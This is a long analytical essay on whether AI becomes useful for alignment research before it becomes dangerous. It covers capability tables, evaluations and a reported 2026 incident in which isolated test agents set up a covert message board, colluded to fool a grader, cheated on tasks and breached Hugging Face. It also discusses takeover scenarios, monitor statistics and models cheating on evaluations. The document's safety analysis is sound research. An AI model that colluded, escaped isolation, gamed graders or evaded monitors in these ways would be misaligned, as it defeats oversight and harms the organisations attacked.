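| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| All | 0.1% |

Defenders who notice only one failure in 100 reduce the chance that at least one copy succeeds by a factor of about seven. But if all the copies act within an hour and the defenders need a day to respond, that chance is 63% no matter how many failures they notice.

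Copies of an agent can help an attacker more by sharing results than by working separately. The agent in the earlier example gets each step of the 32-step network attack right 90% of the time, so it finishes only about 3% of its attacks. If three such agents work separately, the chance that at least one finishes is about 10%. If all three try every step and continue from whichever one succeeded, they all fail at a given step only one time in 1,000, and they finish the attack about 97% of the time. Real attacks don't always allow a second try at a step, and the three agents may tend to fail at the same steps, so 97% is a best case for the attacker.

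### Danger by number alone

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity by working together, even if they were no smarter than people. He left aside why they might want to.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that the first AI able to do any intellectual work a person could do remotely would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. On those assumptions, the computing power used to train the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research on running more copies on the same machines.

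If people tried to switch off the computers running a large population of AIs, Karnofsky thinks the AIs could probably prevent it by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them, or by appearing to work normally on a company's machines while doing something else. He also doubts that AIs from rival companies would restrain each other, since they might side with each other against people. Running only a few AIs may not be safe either. He borrows Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because one escaped AI could copy itself onto all the unused computers.

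The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the AIs would act together. Large groups of people with a common interest often fail to cooperate, and a plot with millions of members is hard to hide. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily, because they have the same training and can exchange information quickly, but the essay gives no evidence that they would.

If Karnofsky is right, that is a problem for plans that rely on an alignment MVP, because the point of building one is to run many copies of it. A company could reach the upper edge of the window just by buying more chips.

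His figures describe a system he imagined for about 2036. Companies don't publish the equivalent figures for their current models, so an update needs rough assumptions. This one assumes that training takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest runs outsiders had estimated by 2025. It also assumes that the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, and writes 50 tokens a second. Each copy then needs 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the amount of computation used for training could run about 800,000 copies for a year.

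That is about 400 times fewer than Karnofsky's estimate, but the number depends on the assumptions. If each copy needs ten times as much computing power to run, which is plausible for agents that repeatedly process long documents, the number falls to 80,000. A larger training run raises it in proportion. Karnofsky's argument doesn't yet apply to today's copies, more because they aren't the all-round human-level workers he had in mind than because there are too few of them. Companies already run them in large numbers, and in July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for a single set of tests.

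### The Hugging Face incident

The tests were part of ExploitGym. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Each agent was supposed to work without access to the internet or other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI, reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July.

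Agents that couldn't solve their tasks discovered that a shared service for installing software let them leave notes for one another. About 1,200 agents used it to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, gained control of parts of its production systems, and downloaded private code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the others ran on Sol.

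To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a piece of data that proves it broke in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on any task within four hours. But their written reasoning shows they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the grader. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on stealing answers as a motive, because the agents had guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. On either account, the agents wanted passing scores for themselves and each other. METR didn't investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

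METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The clearest example involves grading, which an agent can never observe because it stops running once it submits its answer. Using the message board, an agent could arrange for information about the grading to reach others after it had stopped. Some agents did this even though it might make them fail their own tasks, and others recruited agents for risky experiments, choosing ones with little of their budget left.

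The agents also developed ways to assign work, reserve shared resources and object to each other's plans. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But the coordination was uneven. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none of them replied.

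Nobody has run the same agents alone, and METR cautions that it is hard to know how difficult some of the milestones were. The group never found a general way to fool the grader, so some of the teamwork may have been a distraction. Individual agents also took several of the decisive steps in the attack, and the others then copied their discoveries. The incident shows that testing one isolated agent can miss things that many agents will do, but it doesn't show that harmless agents become dangerous together, because these agents were already skilled hackers.

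Propensity also matters more when there are many copies. One agent set up the main message board. Of the 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. If only one agent in 10,000 would start something like this, a company running 10,000 agents should expect it to happen about once. How willing the other agents are to follow then matters more than how rare the first one is.

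Production safeguards might have helped. OpenAI reported from its own preliminary experiments that the system prompt and tools from its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. But a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would still leave seven.

On 27 June, before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the same service as a message board. They advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the service. It replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The company has since expanded its monitoring, and says the current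 system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. OpenAI's report describes it as the first known case of an automated group of agents acting offensively without authorisation.

### Thresholds for a group

Researchers had warned about groups of agents before any of this happened. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) considered the possibility that artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do any task people routinely do, first appears as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the report. Such a group might become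 much more capable overnight if someone introduced a better coordinating program, even if no one trained a new model.

Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for tasks in many fields that a network of agents routinely solves but no member can solve alone. Monitors would track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, how fast new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents are settling into a stable, heavily communicating cluster. Restrictions on a group could take effect when it uses an unusual share of computing power, creates new agents quickly, or suddenly improves on benchmarks. The researchers recommend keeping some of these triggers secret because agents may learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. They don't set any numerical thresholds.

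They also suggest that many agents may be easier to govern than one very powerful system, because people can observe communication between agents more easily than processes inside a model. The Hugging Face incident counts against this. The agents communicated through a service meant for something else, and the leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI didn't grasp the significance of the first message board when staff found it. People can supervise interactions only if they know where the agents are talking. The group was also less of a patchwork than Tomašev and colleagues imagined. Nearly all its members were copies of one model, and they differed less in skill than in what they had discovered and how much budget they had left.

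*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the ways groups of AIs can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The message board is an example of collusion, because agents that should have worked separately cooperated to defeat the test. Miscoordination and conflict can cause accidents, but they also make a group worse at deliberate harm. Simply counting copies will therefore tend to overestimate what a group can do.

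Another paper on agent economies, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), points out that checking each agent doesn't show that the whole system is safe. Of the developers' thresholds, only those for AI R&D automation come close to describing a group of copies, because some of them measure a company's overall progress, and every copy contributes to that progress.

A cyber threshold for groups of agents would have to specify the number of copies, their total budget and whether they can communicate. For example, a developer could give the 32-step network attack to 100 agents working separately and then to 100 that can share results, with the same total budget. The difference would measure what communication adds. The result would be weak evidence about 10,000 agents, and the test would need much stronger containment than OpenAI had in July.

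### Do numbers also make AI useful sooner?

Many copies can do more research as well as more damage. If a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 tries, 1,000 independent tries have the same 63% chance of producing a proof, and Lean can pick it out from the failures. So in mathematics, running more copies lowers the ability a model needs to be useful, just as it can lower the ability a model needs to be dangerous.

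Alignment research gains less from many copies because much of it is hard to check. Suppose 1,000 copies each propose an answer to a conceptual question and only one answer is right. A reviewer who accepts right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 2% of the time will accept about 20 wrong answers, so each accepted answer has only about a 4% chance of being right. An attacker often doesn't have this problem, since a break-in visibly works or fails.

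METR's investigation of the incident is an example of what many copies of a model can and can't do for research. The investigators used large groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. In six days, with roughly $400,000 in free credits, they gained an understanding of the incident that they say would have been completely infeasible to reach by hand in that time.

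Using copies of Sol made the investigation much faster, but checking the work became the bottleneck. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators couldn't fully check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, so its summaries may have been too charitable to them. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators, since copies of Sol had taken part in the incident.

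The agents on the message board had a similar weakness. They spent days trying to fool a grader that read transcripts, but OpenAI hadn't used one, so the answers they worked out in the first few hours would have passed. Having many copies didn't correct the mistake. A shared error would be much more serious in alignment research, as in the earlier example of ten papers that all rely on one wrong theory.

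For harms where it is quickly clear whether an attempt has worked, running more copies therefore probably narrows the window, because it lowers the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous more than the level at which it becomes useful for alignment research.

Developers could keep the window wider by preventing their research copies from talking freely to each other and having people pass on only the results they have checked. This would slow the research somewhat, but much of the speed is wasted anyway if people can't keep up with the checking. Enforcing the restriction is harder. In July, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate got around the isolation with a tool they needed for their work.

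## What have the models of 2024 to 2026 shown?

If there is a window between a particular useful task and a particular harm, there should have been a time when models could do the task but could not yet cause the harm. By late 2026, people had tested enough models for both usefulness and danger to compare when each ability appeared. The comparison is rough because evidence of usefulness comes mostly from tasks that a computer can score and from developers' own records, while evidence of danger comes from simulated attacks, trials with volunteers and a few accidents.

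### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how far models have come. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and records how long the task takes a skilled person. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a curve to the model's chance of success. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

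where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long, so a 16-hour horizon would mean about four hours of work that it does fairly reliably.

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January, using a larger set of tasks. The 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). METR has since corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had a horizon of about 12 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

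The horizon therefore grew at least sixteenfold in little more than a year. The last value is only a lower limit, because a model must fail enough long tasks for anyone to estimate the length at which its success rate falls. The horizons were measured on software tasks, so they are better evidence of how well models do the engineering part of research than of how well they choose what to study.

### The record, model by model

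The table shows what each model could do for research and the danger people found in it. Dates are release dates, except for Claude Opus 4.8, where they are test dates. The figure for OpenAI's o3 comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and the 2024 figure for reproducing research comes from Anthropic.

| When | Model | What it could do for research | What danger people found |
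|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Leading models of the year | Reproduce published results, given the code and data, about 20% of the time | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI applies its stricter weapons safeguards to a model |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Time horizon of about 1.8 hours | Beats 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Can't do an entry-level researcher's job, according to Anthropic's staff | Anthropic can't rule out real help for novices with known weapons |
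| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Time horizon of about 3.6 hours | OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology a month earlier |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Time horizon of about 5.3 hours | Uplift for biologists just under Anthropic's warning level |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon of about 12 hours | Averages 16 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Time horizon of at least 16 hours | Completes the whole attack in up to 6 of 10 runs |
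| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Helps to train a smaller model, saving weeks of work, according to OpenAI | Some copies join the attack on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Outscores human proposals for reducing measurable faults, but fails at open-ended research | Tries to cheat in 2.4% of research transcripts |
| September 2026 | Astra | Credited with ten mathematical results | OpenAI treats it as Critical in cybersecurity |
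| November 2026 | Anthropic's models together | Help Anthropic progress about twice as fast as a year earlier | Anthropic declares its threshold for faster AI research met |

In April 2026 a model first completed the simulated network attack. In the same month, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced agents that worked on the well-defined alignment problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that these agents outperformed human researchers. So for supervised alignment research and an attack on a weakly defended network, the gap between useful and dangerous capability was close to zero.

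The table has no date for an AI that can do open-ended research alone, so that capability arrives at least eight months after the simulated attack. It also has no date for an AI able to disempower humanity. Supervised research has been available since April at the latest, so by December the window between it and the ability to disempower humanity had been open for at least eight months.

The last row lists Anthropic's faster progress in both columns because it is the most striking evidence that AI helps research and also what the company classes as dangerous under its threshold.

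### How much of the work AI does inside the companies

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how much of the company's AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, an AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says the AI "leads" the work.

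According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that over 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, the level of close collaboration, and that Claude did not work without people in any area measured. Roughly two-thirds of the work was therefore at AL3.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias toward Claude would have raised the February figure too, so it can't explain most of the increase. A change in how staff describe their work might explain some of it. If people wrote "I ran the experiment with Claude" in February and "Claude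 ran the experiment" in August, the index would rise even if they had divided the work the same way.

OpenAI made a bolder claim in September, when its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is close to the second of the four standards of usefulness, supervised research on well-specified tasks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

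By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of an agent's work count the same whether the idea is good or bad. OpenAI also reports that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

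Human attention is a bottleneck at Anthropic too. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees, but that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If those hours include the waiting, agents do only about 1.2 hours of work for each hour an employee works. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The Decoder reports that checking code has become a bottleneck at the company.

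Staff estimates of their own speed are much higher than any of this suggests. According to gentic.news, which summarises Anthropic's own account, the median of 130 research staff polled in March put their output with Mythos Preview at about four times the usual. By October, some employees answering informal polls thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR (2026) had already objected to relying on such answers in its review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey cited there provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, because of how the questions were framed and how coarse they were, and because people have a poor record of estimating their own gains. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it.

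In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at almost twice their earlier pace. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR had access to unreleased models' scores, computing data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. It thought the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's staff used the models mainly as assistants, which is consistent with the R&D Automation Index. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), so a good part of a doubling would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

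The figure may be too high or too low. METR warned that the benchmarks behind it measure tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But automating more tasks could speed up progress more than the trend implies. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster.

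### Alignment research with a score

None of these measures is specific to alignment. The best evidence on alignment comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), in which AI agents reduced ten known faults in AI models. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one fault at a time, such as deception or giving in to a jailbreak. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents saw one another's scores and code before trying again. Each team had up to 48 hours.

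The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes. If the untrained model gets 40% on a test of honesty and the trained one gets 70%, the method has closed half of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the shares with a geometric mean so that an agent couldn't win by doing well on one easy test. A geometric mean multiplies the shares together and takes the root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

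The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, without a significant loss on three tests of general ability. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals closed 20%. This comparison understates how well people did, because the human figure is an average over six researchers, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

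The people also couldn't test an idea and improve it, while the agents could do so about 150 times. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and each measurement had a typical error of five points, the best score would be about 63%. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents, and on those tests the top method still beat the untrained model every time. They see the comparison as a reason for people to choose or build the tests, agents to search for methods, and people to refine what the agents find.

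They also found that agents given an experienced human researcher's idea to start from did no better at this kind of work than agents that chose their own direction, a result that is harder to explain away.

Anthropic also had a weaker model correct a stronger one, which is closer to what plans for an alignment MVP need. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix faults in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours the agent tried over 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning of a commercial model, and a score on known faults is weak evidence about faults for which no test exists.

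### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite kind of task with the same model. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment. The other was about detecting when data in tables has changed from what a model expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate computing power for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

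The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer complained that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

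The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first approaches. They gave up the ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets, and never started again. They asked other AI tools to review their drafts and received mostly the right criticisms, but added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their credits unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of these failures, but Sol spent all of its money in just over two days.

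The study was small, with five runs on two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They also could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Still, the papers scored 1 or 2 out of 6, low enough that a friendlier reviewer would probably have rejected them too.

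Together with the alignment agents' results, the study gives unusually direct evidence about the lower edge of the window. Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers when it got automated feedback after every attempt on whether it had improved, but failed when it had to decide for itself whether an approach was worth keeping. The agents may have succeeded in the first case because automated tests evaluated their work. An alignment MVP would have to evaluate its own work, which is the part of research the agents did worst.

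That weakness may not be permanent. According to gentic.news's account of Anthropic's figures, Claude chose a better next step in research sessions than the human researcher had in 51% of cases in November 2025 and in 64% by April 2026. However, picking the better of two next steps is easier than noticing, on the second day of six, that the whole plan is wrong.

### What models could do and what they did

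The danger column mixes several kinds of evidence. The virology questions, weapons-planning trials and simulated network attack measure what a model could do in a test, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical belongs in this group too. When people did use models to cause harm, as the group that spied with Claude Code did, they set the aims, and the harm depended on whom they attacked.

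In other cases, models broke into real systems without anyone asking them to. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents caused real harm, though not on a large scale. They are better evidence of how models tend to behave, and of how well the tests were set up, than of the limits of what models can do. The breaches did show that the models could break into those organisations, but a locked-down test would have shown the same skill without harming anyone.

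OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, and the company paused it for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it restricted Astra further because of early evidence of critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Unlike the July measures, which slowed reinforcement learning as a whole, the August restrictions mostly moved it from Astra to other models.

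Anthropic has published figures on how often its agents do things they shouldn't. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August, and Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through. If every blocked action was dangerous and the monitor caught 99% of such actions, about 200 dangerous actions went ahead in August.

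Misbehaviour in alignment research matters more than these numbers suggest, because it can spoil the help that models in the window are supposed to provide. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic found that Claude could cheat by extracting test answers from a remote server and by selecting favourable results. In the study of ten faults, a monitor, which was a copy of Opus 4.8, found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but doubts that it always will.

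Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour and found little. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the lead agent caught all five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported results. But one agent published an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository. The agents in this study had less to gain from cheating because they had no automatic score to raise.

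### Two readings

One reading of this record is that the window exists and the world has been inside it for some time. AI speeds up research at the leading companies and can reduce the faults in model behavior that people know how to measure, and it has done both without a catastrophe. Opus 4.8 is a problem for anyone who held in 2021 that any AI useful for alignment research would already be lethal. Pessimists can reply that reducing measurable faults was never the kind of alignment research they had in mind, and Yudkowsky did allow for weak systems that were safe but not much help.

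The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that current models are still too weak to disempower humanity, since a capable model might not have tried. Another reason to think they are too weak is that a takeover would require much better judgement than agents showed in two cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to fool a grader that didn't exist, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested couldn't change course over six days.

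How useful the window has been is a separate question. Raj reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power it used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that safety research often needs less computing power. Even so, most of the extra speed from AI is going into building stronger models, which brings the end of the window closer.

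On the other reading, signs of danger appeared before AI could do open-ended research. By the time agents failed at such research in August 2026, a model had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network and hundreds of agents had broken into a real company. Since no system can yet do research alone, plans can no longer rely on an alignment MVP arriving before AI can do serious damage in cyberspace.

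This reading doesn't show that there is no window before a takeover, because it compares a very demanding kind of usefulness with a fairly modest kind of harm. Neither an alignment MVP nor an AI able to disempower humanity exists, and the record can't show which will come first. The record does show that developers will have to contain and monitor an MVP from its first day, because a system with much weaker judgement can already break out of a badly built test.

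People inside the companies seem to hold both views at once. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the weekend when OpenAI published evidence that AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers of that acceleration. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Using AI to speed up alignment research while calling for a slowdown makes sense mainly if the window is open now but may not stay open.

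## How can anyone tell where a model stands?

A developer who plans to use the window has to know roughly where its models are in it. Otherwise it may stop too early and lose the most capable help it could safely have had, or discover the upper edge only after passing it. Heron's planning score was known because it was made up for the example. With a real model, people have to infer ability from tests, which are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

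### What a failed test leaves open

When a model completes a task, that gives a lower bound on its ability, because it might do harder tasks under a better setup. Claiming that a model is passively safe requires an upper bound. A failed test doesn't provide one, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, different tools or more attempts.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI stressed that these results show only Astra's minimum capabilities, and thinks its real ones are probably greater.

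A model can also fail every attempt in a test and still be able to do the task. One with a true success rate of 22% would fail 12 times out of 12 about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 failures in a row. A typical Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and cover only one network, one prompt and one set of tools.

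Testers can get closer to an upper bound on a model's ability by giving it an easier task that the harm requires. If a model can't spot a software flaw when someone shows it the right page of code, it almost certainly can't find such flaws in a whole program. This was a good argument while models failed the easy tasks, but it can't show that a model that passes them is safe.

### Poor tools, easy tests and too few long tasks

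A model's score always depends partly on the software around it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic noted that the teams had significant operational problems, some of which may have come from its products and tools rather than the model. Better tools might have raised the scores with the same model.

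Tests that are too easy cause a different error. By February 2026, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost all of them. In the formula for time horizons, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *t* has a 50% horizon of

*h* = *t* × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β)

Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours and a model passes 80% of them. Its horizon is then 64 hours if β is 1, 32 hours if β is 2 and 256 hours if β is 0.5. The test contains no tasks that long, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) similarly reports that its results became more sensitive to choices in the analysis as it ran out of long enough tasks.

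The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are uncertain too. METR measures a task's length by the average time of the people who completed it, which leaves out those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data give a better idea of how fast models are improving than of how capable they are. But the estimated speed also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's new task set in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

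Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

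In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. Outsiders also usually can't test the strongest models. The Indian Express lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released by early November.

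### 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one scoring decision can matter. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same agent software. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

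METR normally marks such attempts as failures. Under that rule, Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because doing so left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

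The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers exclude the four cheating attempts. None of these rates measures the model's ability to do the tasks honestly, because it might have solved some of those four if it hadn't cheated.

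How to score cheating probably depends on which edge of the window people want to measure. Cheating should count as failure when measuring usefulness, because the work didn't get done, but not when measuring danger, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test takes some of the skill an attacker needs. The same transcripts can therefore place a model low on usefulness and higher on danger.

METR still had to reach a judgement, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI R&D. That was reasonable, but a trend can't reveal a sudden jump, which is one of the main things a safety test should detect. About two weeks later, copies of Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about AI research, but it shows how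 little we can infer about one danger from a judgement about another.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

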